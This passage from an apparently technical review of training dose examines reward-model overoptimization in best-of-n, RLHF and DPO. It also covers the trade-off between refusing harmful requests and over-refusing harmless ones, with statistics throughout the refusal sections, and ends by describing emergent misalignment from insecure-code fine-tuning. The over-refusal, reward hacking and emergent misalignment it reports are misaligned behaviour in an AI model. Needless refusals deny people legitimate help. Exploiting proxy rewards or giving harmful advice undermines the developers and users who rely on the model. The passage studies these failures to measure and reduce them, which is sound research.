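In the best-of-n example, reward peaks at about 1,400 samples. But 16 samples already give a reward of 0.99, nearly 80% of the maximum, and 60,000 samples still give 1.16. The reinforcement learning curve is just as flat near its peak. Stopping at 10 nats instead of 20 would keep 95% of the peak reward, so a developer unsure of the peak's location loses little by stopping early.

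The position of the peak is much harder to estimate than its height because, in the reinforcement learning formula, the position depends exponentially on $a/b$. If $b$ were 0.35 instead of 0.4, the KL divergence at the peak would double to 41 nats.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $a$ for every size, and only $b$ fell as the proxy grew. By the formulas above, a smaller $b$ raises the peak and moves it further out, so a better reward model makes a larger dose worthwhile.

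More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than collecting more. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal test loss are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and amount of data. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a clear exception. The study trained Qwen3 models to write stories with online DPO, in which a judge model repeatedly compares new pairs of responses from the model being trained. Some judges reasoned in writing before each verdict, while others gave only the verdict.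 On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the models trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak gold rating. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Even so, accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict which judge a model could safely optimize against for longer.

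The size of the model in training had surprisingly little effect in the original experiments. The 6-billion-parameter model started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Those experiments compared only two sizes, and Raychev and colleagues found that larger models peaked earlier with reasoning judges. Their 8-billion-parameter model peaked at around step 130, the 4-billion one at around step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of the run, at about step 460. They counted steps, whereas Gao and colleagues measured divergence, so the two results do not directly conflict.

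Adding a KL penalty made the run level off sooner, much as early stopping would, but did not change the gold reward the model reached at a given divergence. It did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence, which made the proxy more misleading. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and in the case of the reference resets described earlier, how the model reached a given divergence did matter.

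Collecting new preferences from the partly trained model is another way to postpone the decline. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, and $a$ and $b$ stay the same, adding up the $k$ curves gives

$$R=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

Each extra round helps less. At the same total distance, going from one round to two adds $0.69\,bd$, and going from three to four adds $0.29\,bd$. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. Gold scores improved over the rounds, but for most variants the gains tailed off after the third, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. This roughly agrees with the formula, but the assumption of constant coefficients is doubtful, because the best variant trained each new reward model on all the preferences so far, which made the later reward models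 more accurate.

### Why KL cannot compare doses across methods

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak reward, so at the same divergence, the best-of-n model was much further along its rise and fall. Best-of-n only selects among responses that the original model wrote, and its divergence grows roughly with $\log n$. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model from the previous step, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

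Much of that movement may be unrelated to reward. Suppose the original model opens 1% of its answers with a certain phrase, and training makes it do so every time. This change alone adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, of KL divergence, about as much as best-of-270 sampling does. The phrase may have no effect on either reward model's score.

A best-of-n peak at 6 nats is therefore no reason to stop a reinforcement learning run at 6 nats. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods looked more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two rewards and peaked at a higher gold reward. KL divergence is still a useful measure of dose within one method, because the reward curves plotted against it are smooth and their peaks are consistent.

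### Why noise is not enough

If the proxy contains random errors, selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. This overestimation does not by itself explain why reward falls, because an overestimated response can still be the best one.

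Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with an average of zero. The expected gold score of a response with proxy score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold}\mid\text{proxy}=s]=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the noise varies as much as the gold score, half of every additional point of proxy reward is real. More noise makes the line less steep, but its slope never becomes negative. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a more general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are at least exponentially rare, and also independent of true quality, and if true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality as far as one likes. (Heavy-tailed errors break this guarantee.)

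Kwa and colleagues think that independence fails in practice, and this can cause the decline. A proxy learns from responses that the original model tends to write, so its errors can become systematic as optimization moves the model away from them. Gao and colleagues attribute the loss coefficient $b$ mainly to this kind of failure. They attribute the difference between the slope of the proxy reward and the gain coefficient $a$ to noise.

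A toy example with response length shows how it works. Let $x$ be the length of a response, in standard deviations above the original model's average, and suppose that $x$ is normally distributed. The proxy has learned that longer is better, and its score is simply $x$. The gold reward is $x/\sqrt{2}-0.1(x^2-1)$, which rises up to a length of about $x=3.5$ and then falls. The exact solution of the RLHF objective from the previous section shifts the average length to $m=1/\beta$ and leaves the spread unchanged. The KL divergence is then $m^2/2$, so $m=\sqrt{2}\,d$, and the average gold reward is

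$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}}-0.1\,m^2=d\,(1-0.2\,d)$$

This is the best-of-n curve with the same constants as in the table. The example also makes it clear why the proxy is wrong. Only about one in 5,000 of the original model's responses is longer than $x=3.5$, so the training comparisons would include almost none in which extra length hurts. (The example does not explain the logarithm in the curve for reinforcement learning.)

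Some evidence for this account comes from school mathematics, where each problem has a correct answer, so performance can be measured without a gold model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the same rise and fall in best-of-n performance on the GSM8K problem set with several reward models. In the paper, lowering the scores of unfamiliar-looking responses kept performance improving as n grew. Random noise alone would not have produced the decline that this correction removed.

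The single peak is still an assumption. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the average true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction or turns exactly once as n increases. This holds if true quality itself rises and then falls as the proxy score increases, but not for every bounded reward. Suppose a response is worth 1 if its proxy score is between the 60th and 80th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The average reward is then 0.20 at n = 1, 0.30 at n = 3, 0.03 at n = 20 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so the curve turns twice.

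### Overoptimization without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each method. In place of the gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones.

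For all three methods, the win rate rose with divergence up to a point and then fell. With weak KL constraints, the largest models usually did best after only a quarter of an epoch. The decline over whole epochs in the earlier DPO experiments may therefore have begun well before the first measurement. IPO was the least prone to the decline. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference and started getting worse almost immediately, so model size mattered more here than it had for Gao and colleagues.

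The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The win rates are therefore evidence for a hump when plotted against $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, but they don't distinguish between the two formulas.

The decline happens because preference pairs leave most of the model's behaviour undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three possible responses. The data contain two contradictory judgements, A over B and B over A. Response C never appears, so there is no evidence about its quality. If A and B start out equally likely, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. A model that gives A and B 50% each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 0.1% each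 and C 99.8%.

The researchers also trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences not in the data. This also helps explain why neither the training loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs tracked the language models' win rate. Both are measured on the responses in the data, while the win rate depends on what the model writes.

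### How far a given amount of data can take a model

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Let $K$ be the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence the developer allows, and $M$ the number of comparisons. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The average gain over the original model then satisfies

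$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof combines two limits. The first comes from the divergence budget. A standard inequality bounds the gain by $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. This bound is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about other responses, so their expected reward is the average. At best, the policy gets the highest of about $2pM$ normally distributed rewards. The expected value of this maximum grows like $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$.

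The researchers also show that a policy can come close to this limit. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, compare every pair and choose the best relevant one that the divergence budget allows. For large budgets and datasets, this comes within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the limit.

The data limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. If every response were relevant to every prompt ($p=1$), using 500 times as many comparisons (300,000 instead of 600) would raise the reward at that limit by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

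To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses and found the n at which best-of-n gave the highest average gold reward. With noiseless labels, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. When random noise changed about a third of the labels, it explained 95% to 96%. Reweighting the sampled responses by $\exp(r/\beta)$, as in the exact RLHF solution, gave similar results.

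Plain $\log M$ fitted nearly as well, at 99.0% against 99.2% for the smallest proxy, while $\sqrt{M}$ reached only 80%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so part of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

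The practical advice is to let the divergence budget $K$ grow with $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data would justify about 2.3 more nats, so a developer whose best-of-n curve peaked at 6 nats with 10,000 comparisons might look for the new peak near 8.3 nats with 100,000. In best-of-n, the divergence is about $\log n-1$, so the rule means increasing $n$ in proportion to the amount of data. The rule does not give the right budget for the first dataset, because $p$ is unknown. Nobody has yet tested it on models whose weights change during optimization, which use divergence much less efficiently.

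The bound limits the gain but does not imply a decline. In the proof, the ideal proxy scores each response by its expected gold reward given all the comparisons. Raising the average score raises the average gold reward by the same amount, so a larger budget cannot reduce it. Real proxies fall short of this ideal, and a budget larger than the data support gives optimization more opportunity to exploit their errors.

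### What a gold reward model leaves out

Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates real training, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. But even a much larger model does not reproduce everything about human judgement.

People disagree with one another and with themselves. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that this disagreement affects the shape of the curve. Optimizing for too long on real human preferences reduced quality. Training on labels from GPT-4 with a single prompt did not reproduce the decline, even though those labels matched human choices 65% of the time, almost as often as people matched each other (66%). The researchers reproduced the decline only after they combined 13 simulated annotators and flipped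 a quarter of the labels at random. Gao and colleagues used perfectly consistent labels, so with human labels the peak might come earlier than their curves suggest.

A gold model can also miss the same flaws as the proxy, especially if both come from the same model family. In the riddle example, the gold model scored the pothole higher than the sponge. Raychev and colleagues found that in one of the runs their gold model rated highest, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. When a different, larger judge compared stories from the verdict-only and reasoning runs at their peaks, it preferred the verdict-only ones in only 42 of 80 cases. Human readers might have put the peak somewhere else or ranked the methods differently.

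Human labels can also be wrong, because people sometimes choose what only appears to be good. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. If the same people had supplied the gold score, it would have kept rising.

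## Refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones

A gold reward is a single number, so it can't show whether a model lost reward by complying with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. Safety training is meant to reduce the first error, but it often increases the second. Whether this increase is avoidable depends on how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

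### A threshold for danger

Suppose that a model gives every prompt a danger score and refuses whenever the score is above a threshold. The scores of harmless but alarming-looking prompts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. The scores of harmful prompts have the same spread, but their average is δ higher. Safety training lowers the threshold. If the model refuses a share $H$ of the harmful prompts, the share $F$ of harmless prompts that it refuses is

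$$F=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(H)-\delta\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. (Psychologists use the same model, called signal detection theory, for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise.)

| Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused, δ = 2 | Cost of one more point of harmful refusals, δ = 2 | Harmless prompts refused, δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
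| 80% | 12% | 0.7 points | 2% |
| 95% | 36% | 3.6 points | 9% |
| 99% | 63% | 14 points | 25% |

With δ fixed, lowering the threshold always increases over-refusal, and each additional percentage point of harmful prompts refused adds more over-refusal than the last. A larger δ gives a better curve. When the model refuses 95% of harmful prompts, raising δ from 2 to 3 cuts over-refusal from 36% to 9%.

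The formula also gives a rough test for published results. If a method cuts over-refusal from 36% to 12% but also cuts refusal of harmful prompts from 95% to 80%, it did nothing that a higher threshold wouldn't have done. One can check this by calculating δ from the rates before the change, then using it to estimate the over-refusal that a threshold shift alone would have produced at the new rate of harmful refusal. The test is approximate because real scores needn't be normal. Values of δ are comparable only between models tested on the same prompts, since harder harmless prompts give a smaller δ for the same model.

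### Longer training

Lu and colleagues tracked refusals while they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on their mix of ordinary instructions and refusals. Early in training, the model answered most of both the harmful and harmless prompts in XSTest. As training went on, it refused more of the harmful prompts, and its compliance with the harmless ones dropped sharply. The tendency to refuse also spread beyond alarming prompts. For normal prompts, such as a request to describe how a hurricane forms, the total probability of a fixed list of refusal phrases reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training.

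Their explanation starts from how one training step on a prompt $x$ with response $y$ changes the output for another prompt $x'$. For the first token of the response, the change is approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\,|x')\approx-\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y)$$

Here η is the learning rate and $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's output scores on $x$. $K$ multiplies the gradients of the two prompts' output scores, so it measures how much a weight update for one prompt affects the other. $A$ converts changes in output scores into changes in log-probability. If $K$ is near zero, learning to refuse $x$ has little effect on the model's response to $x'$. Lu and colleagues estimated $K$ for 25 prompts of each kind and found it was high between harmful and alarming-looking harmless prompts and stayed fairly stable throughout training. This fits the threshold model, because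 ordinary safety training pushed both kinds of prompt towards refusal without making them less alike.

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, give an extreme example. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. One version of their training data contained only refusals, about 40,000 of them, all to political prompts.

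| | Untrained | After four epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of manipulative political prompts | 9.5% | 84.8% |
| Unsafe responses, average of three general tests | 26.3% | 0.14% |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 2.0% | 74.0% |

The general tests and XSTest are mostly not about politics, so the model had learned to refuse much more than its training examples covered. If we count every safe response as a refusal, the untrained model has a δ of about 2.7. Lowering the threshold until only 0.14% of responses were unsafe would then raise over-refusal to about 62%. The actual figure was 74%, so the training bought its safety entirely with over-refusal and may have made the model slightly worse at telling prompts apart. (The second part is uncertain, because 0.14% corresponds to at most eight unsafe responses out of 2,915.)

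The same base model did much better with ThinkSafe, an earlier method on which López-Ávila and colleagues based theirs. ThinkSafe trains a model on its own refusals to a broad range of harmful prompts. In the published results, Qwen3-8B averaged 5.6% unsafe responses on the same three tests, with 1.2% over-refusal on XSTest. A threshold shift alone would have raised over-refusal to about 14%. The two projects may have used different prompt subsets and sampling settings, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

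Over-refusal can fall with more epochs. When López-Ávila and colleagues added 5,000 harmless prompts with answers from an outside dataset to the training mix, over-refusal on XSTest was 25.2% after four epochs and 13.2% after twelve. Across their runs, later versions of the model often refused fewer harmless prompts but gave more unsafe responses, although both rates fluctuated within individual runs. In runs repeated with a second random seed, over-refusal differed by as much as eight percentage points at the same epoch, so small changes between epochs mean little.

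Extra training can also leave refusals unchanged. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reports that DPO was tried on an earlier version of the model, with refusals as the preferred responses, before the switch to supervised fine-tuning. After 153 steps, the model ranked nearly every training pair correctly but refused none of 16 new harmful prompts. Training had made the refusal in each pair more likely relative to the other response, but not by enough to change which token the model chose first when it wrote its own answer.

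### The share of safety data

In *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta varied the amount of safety data used to train the model. They kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added safety examples in six amounts, from none to about 100,000. Safety scores rose and helpfulness scores stayed about the same. False refusals on ordinary prompts increased but stayed at or below 0.05%. On 210 harmless prompts written to look risky, they rose from 15% to 27%. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have concluded that the safety data had almost no downside.

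For Llama 3, Meta compared many mixes of safety and helpfulness data and plotted each by its rates of harmful responses and false refusals. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to be comparably safe. The larger model also had a better balance between the two errors, which corresponds to a larger δ in the threshold model.

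More recent experiments show that the share of safety data is, by itself, a poor predictor of how well a model resists attacks. *DataRx* fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and translation, with one safety example for every 100 task examples. The table gives the average attack success rate across the tasks.

| Safety data | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
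| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, selected | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, selected | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

At the same 1% dose, the Llama model ranged from much safer to much less safe than with no safety data. Some of the "safety" examples in BeaverTails don't show safe behaviour. In one, a user asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the response goes along with the idea.

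The selection method in *DataRx* looks for refusals that the model has yet to learn. It gives each example a refusal score by comparing the model's internal activations on that example with its average activations on known refusals and on known harmful answers. It then picks the examples in which the dataset's response scores furthest above the model's own response to the same prompt. Much of the benefit, however, comes from considering only harmful prompts paired with refusals. A baseline that also kept only refusals and spread them evenly over types of harm lowered the Llama model's rate on BeaverTails from 59.2% to 27.9%, about two thirds of the whole improvement.

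Evaluating safety training also requires measuring how often models refuse harmless requests. When the researchers varied the share of safety data in training on school mathematics, safer models generally refused more of the harmless prompts in XSTest. In the exceptions described earlier, more safety data made models less safe, so even the direction in which the refusal threshold shifts depends on the training examples.

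The other data in the training mix also affect how often a model refuses harmless requests. The *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* team had roughly equal amounts of general and safety-related data until they expanded the refusals to 1,539 examples and left the general data at 200. The general data's share fell to 10.6%, and the model began to refuse half of the harmless test prompts. The team fixed this in two steps without removing any refusals.

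| Version | Refusal examples | General examples | Examples of helping with sensitive requests | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 1,539 | 200 | 145 | 16 of 16 | 17 of 34 |
| v3 | 1,539 | 1,700 | 145 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 34 |
| v4 | 1,539 | 1,700 | 280 | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

In the last step, they repeated examples of helping people in a crisis, because v3 still refused prompts such as a question about how to help a friend in trouble. The controlled scan described earlier also kept the refusals at 1,539, so counting refusals would have given the same dose for all these models.

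It is less clear whether the general data improved δ or just raised the threshold. The drop in over-refusal from 17 to 4 out of 34 is too large to be noise, but 16 harmful prompts are too few to rule out a modest loss of safety. A model that refuses only 85% of harmful prompts would still refuse all 16 about 7% of the time. The team later tested v4 on larger sets, where it refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. They didn't test v2 on these sets, so there is no equally good measurement of it for comparison.

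### The wording of the refusals

Models in *Refuse without Refusal* made fewer false refusals when their training responses kept the explanation but left out the stock apology. The researchers also trained models on the apology alone. Over-refusal on XSTest for Llama-3.1-8B was as follows.

| Training responses | 256 examples | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement only | 52% | 68% | 76% | 84% |
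| Statement and explanation | 61% | 63% | 64% | 65% |
| Explanation only | 29% | 25% | 29% | 30% |

Compliance with the harmful requests in AdvBench was 3% or less in all twelve cases. Increasing the number of bare refusals eightfold therefore barely improved safety on this test and raised over-refusal by 32 points, while the same increase in explanations left over-refusal about the same. With explanations only, over-refusal did rise in some models, from 25% to 32% in a Mistral model, from 32% to 40% in a Gemma model and from 35% to 46% in a Qwen model.

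These rates look high partly because the judge was strict. It counted any response to a harmless prompt that included a disclaimer or ethical caution as a refusal, even when the model answered the question. The comparison between versions is still fair, because the same judge scored them all.

The explanation-only models were also about as safe as the models trained on both parts on harder tests. Across four sets of jailbreaks and other harmful requests, the explanation-only Llama model complied with 20% on average, compared with 21% for the version trained on both parts. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 direct requests, the explanation-only model complied more often when trained on 256 examples (6% against 2%), but its compliance fell to zero with 2,048.

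To find out why an apology would cause false refusals, the researchers moved it within the response. The Llama model refused 61% of the harmless prompts when the apology came first, 42% when it came in the middle, and 40% when it came at the end. Putting "Thank you for asking!" in front of every explanation raised over-refusal from 29% to 56%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. A fixed opening seems to give the model a shortcut, because it needs to learn only when to produce the opening and the rest of the response follows from there.

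The model may then associate that opening with single words. In another experiment, the researchers added the apology only to training responses whose prompts contained one chosen word, about 51 of the 256 examples. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless prompts about shooting, such as where to shoot a good photo, fell from 88% to 72%. When it was another word, compliance with the same prompts stayed at 88% or 90%. The effect was less specific for "money". Compliance with harmless money prompts fell from 60% to 36% when the chosen word was "money", but it also fell to 42% with each of the other words.

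Explanations that name the requested action seemed to work even better. An explanation that begins "Counterfeiting money is illegal" led to 20% over-refusal in the Llama model, compared with 34% for one that begins "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal". But compliance on MaliciousInstruct was also higher, at 5% instead of 2%. δ was almost the same (2.49 and 2.47), so on this test the specific explanations did no more than a higher threshold for refusing would have. On AdvBench, where compliance differed by only one point, the specific explanations still did better.

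A related approach is to have the model reason about a request before answering or refusing it. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) added this safety reflection to the training responses and compared 15 models trained with and without it. The reflection reduced false refusals and left safety about the same.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Even with better wording, a harmful training prompt contains a lot of harmless content. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks for help creating a fake testimonial video with actors posing as customers. Only the deception is harmful, but training also links the phrase "Can you help me" and the idea of creating a video to the refusal. The researchers call these harmless elements refusal triggers.

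To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep everything else. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one legally and retrieve documents. They then trained a Llama 3 model with most of its refusal behaviour already removed, and varied how much of the training loss came from refusals rather than ordinary instructions.

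| Harmless prompt | Refused before training | Refusals 20% of the loss | Refusals 100% of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt with the harm removed | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Close paraphrase | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

At the smaller dose, the model refused less often as the prompts became less similar to the training data, but at the larger dose it refused nearly everything in the table, so similarity made little difference. In a separate comparison of internal activations, the ordinary user prompts that a trained Llama 2 model refused were also closer to the triggers than those it answered.

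This suggests adding harmless training prompts that look like the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples, made from the triggers, with about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The Llama model trained with the Alpaca data refused 57% of ordinary user prompts in the Koala set, 99.9% of the hard prompts in OR-Bench and 96% of school mathematics problems. With the matched examples, these rates fell to 21%, 59% and 1%, while compliance with harmful requests in SORRY-Bench rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

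Xue and colleagues' Alpaca baseline is suspiciously bad, which leaves unusually large room for improvement. Lu and colleagues also mixed refusals with Alpaca data, and their Llama 3 model refused only 41% of OR-Bench prompts and 21% of XSTest prompts. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Lu and colleagues started from the base version of Llama 3 and used a different mix. Similarity also mattered within Xue and colleagues' own method, which is stronger evidence. When they made the added prompts from triggers with several details dropped, the model refused 60% of Koala prompts instead of 21%, while compliance on SORRY-Bench fell only from 8.0% to 4.2%.

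Lu and colleagues address the same problem before refusal training begins. Their method, contrastive refinement, shows the model 250 harmless but alarming-looking prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones. It keeps the later layers frozen and adjusts the earlier ones so that activations move closer together for prompts of the same kind and further apart for prompts of different kinds, focusing on the pairs that are hardest to separate. Ordinary safety training then follows on the same data as before.

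They prove that, under some assumptions, making activations less alike lowers an upper bound on $K$, the quantity through which refusals spread from one prompt to another. Lowering the bound doesn't guarantee a lower $K$, and the proof treats the model as roughly linear near its starting point. But they also measured $K$ afterwards, and it had dropped substantially between harmful and alarming-looking harmless prompts. During the later safety training, the probability of refusing rose for harmful prompts and stayed stable for the other two kinds.

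| Model | Harmful prompts handled safely | Over-refusal on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% → 81% | 28% → 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% → 94% | 66% → 29% |
| Llama-3-8B | 93% → 91% | 41% → 15% |

OR-Bench is a better test here than XSTest because the method used XSTest's prompts for training. Adding the same 250 prompts, with answers, to the ordinary training data helped much less. Over-refusal on OR-Bench fell to 47% for the larger Qwen model, did not change for the Llama model and rose slightly for the smallest model.

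López-Ávila and colleagues made their harmless examples even closer to the harmful ones by writing them in pairs. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one asks for an argument that the force's enforcement was malicious. Without the harmless prompts in training, Qwen3-8B refused 91.9% of the harmful prompts in new pairs and 32.9% of the harmless ones. After the researchers added about 5,000 harmless prompts from the pairs, it refused 87.7% of the harmful prompts and 4.2% of the harmless ones.

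After twelve epochs of training without the pairs, a second model, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, refused 85% of the manipulative requests and 82% of the factual questions about the same subjects, so its high refusal rate mostly reflected the subject of a request rather than whether it was harmful. When training included the harmless halves of the pairs, the model refused 81% of the manipulative requests and 29% of the factual questions.

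This improvement was limited to the subjects the pairs covered. In the twelve-epoch runs, the pairs left over-refusal on XSTest at 13.2% for Qwen3-8B and raised it slightly for the other model, from 18.0% to 19.2%. Developers who want fewer false refusals about medicines or computing would probably need pairs on those subjects too.

The source of the harmless answers also mattered. López-Ávila and colleagues kept the same general prompts but replaced the outside answers with the model's own, after checking that none was a refusal. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2% with one set of refusals and from 25.2% to 4.4% with another, while unsafe responses rose modestly. The model's own answers may have helped because they require less change to its behaviour, but the check also removed bad examples, which could have helped too.

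### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Xue and colleagues describe an inherent tension between stopping unsafe responses and answering harmless requests. The threshold formula can show how much of each improvement came without trading one for the other. The last column below shows what over-refusal would have been if the method had only raised the threshold, by enough to explain its drop in refusals of harmful requests.

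| Change | Harmful prompts refused or handled safely | Over-refusal | Over-refusal predicted from the threshold alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless halves of pairs added, new political pairs | 92% → 88% | 33% → 4% | 25% |
| Contrastive refinement, Qwen2.5-7B on OR-Bench | 95% → 94% | 66% → 29% | 63% |
| Explanations without apologies, MaliciousInstruct and XSTest | 98% → 94% | 61% → 29% | 41% |
| Trigger-matched prompts instead of Alpaca, ordinary prompts | 99% → 92% | 57% → 21% | 27% |
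| Trigger-matched prompts instead of Alpaca, hard OR-Bench prompts | 99% → 92% | 99.9% → 59% | 98% |

All five results are better than a threshold shift alone could achieve, though by very different amounts. For the trigger-matched prompts, a higher threshold could have produced most of the improvement on ordinary user prompts, and the gain beyond that is on the alarming-looking ones. The third row is the least certain because it depends on a difference of four requests out of 100. In the smallest of Lu and colleagues' models, both errors fell at once, which cannot happen by moving along a single curve.

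Reducing harmful compliance does not always increase over-refusal. But for a given model and kind of training data, a larger dose usually increases over-refusal somewhat, and can increase it a great deal when all of the data are refusals. The same is true of a smaller β whenever the reward wrongly favours refusing a harmless prompt.

Better separation can weaken a model's other abilities. GPT-4o-mini rated the general answers of the larger Qwen model after contrastive refinement above those of the ordinary safety-trained version in only 45.8% of comparisons. The figure for the Llama model was 46.0%, and its accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell from 45% to 39%. Lu and colleagues expected some loss of this kind because nothing in the contrastive stage is designed to preserve the model's knowledge.

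Two people can send the same words for different reasons, and no training method can teach a model that sees only those words to tell the two people apart. If 5% of the harmless prompts in a test are also sent by people with bad intentions, a model that always refuses those prompts will have at least 5% over-refusal, however well it separates the rest. Developers can also disagree about the other prompts. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that each developer chooses where to draw the line between persuasion and legitimate political information, so the same answer can count as harmful compliance in one product and ordinary help in another.

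## When longer training increases harmful behaviour

Training on flawed examples can make a model harmful in areas the examples don't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence as a way to make money quickly. Training on secure answers to similar requests did not have this effect. Betley and colleagues called the phenomenon emergent misalignment, and other researchers have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and several other kinds of data.

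The dose in these experiments is harmful or flawed training, the opposite of alignment training, so developers can't use the curves to decide how many safety examples to use. But the curves show how behaviour outside the subject of the training can change as a run gets longer. This matters for alignment training too, because its data contain mistakes, as the BeaverTails examples showed.

### The task comes before the harm

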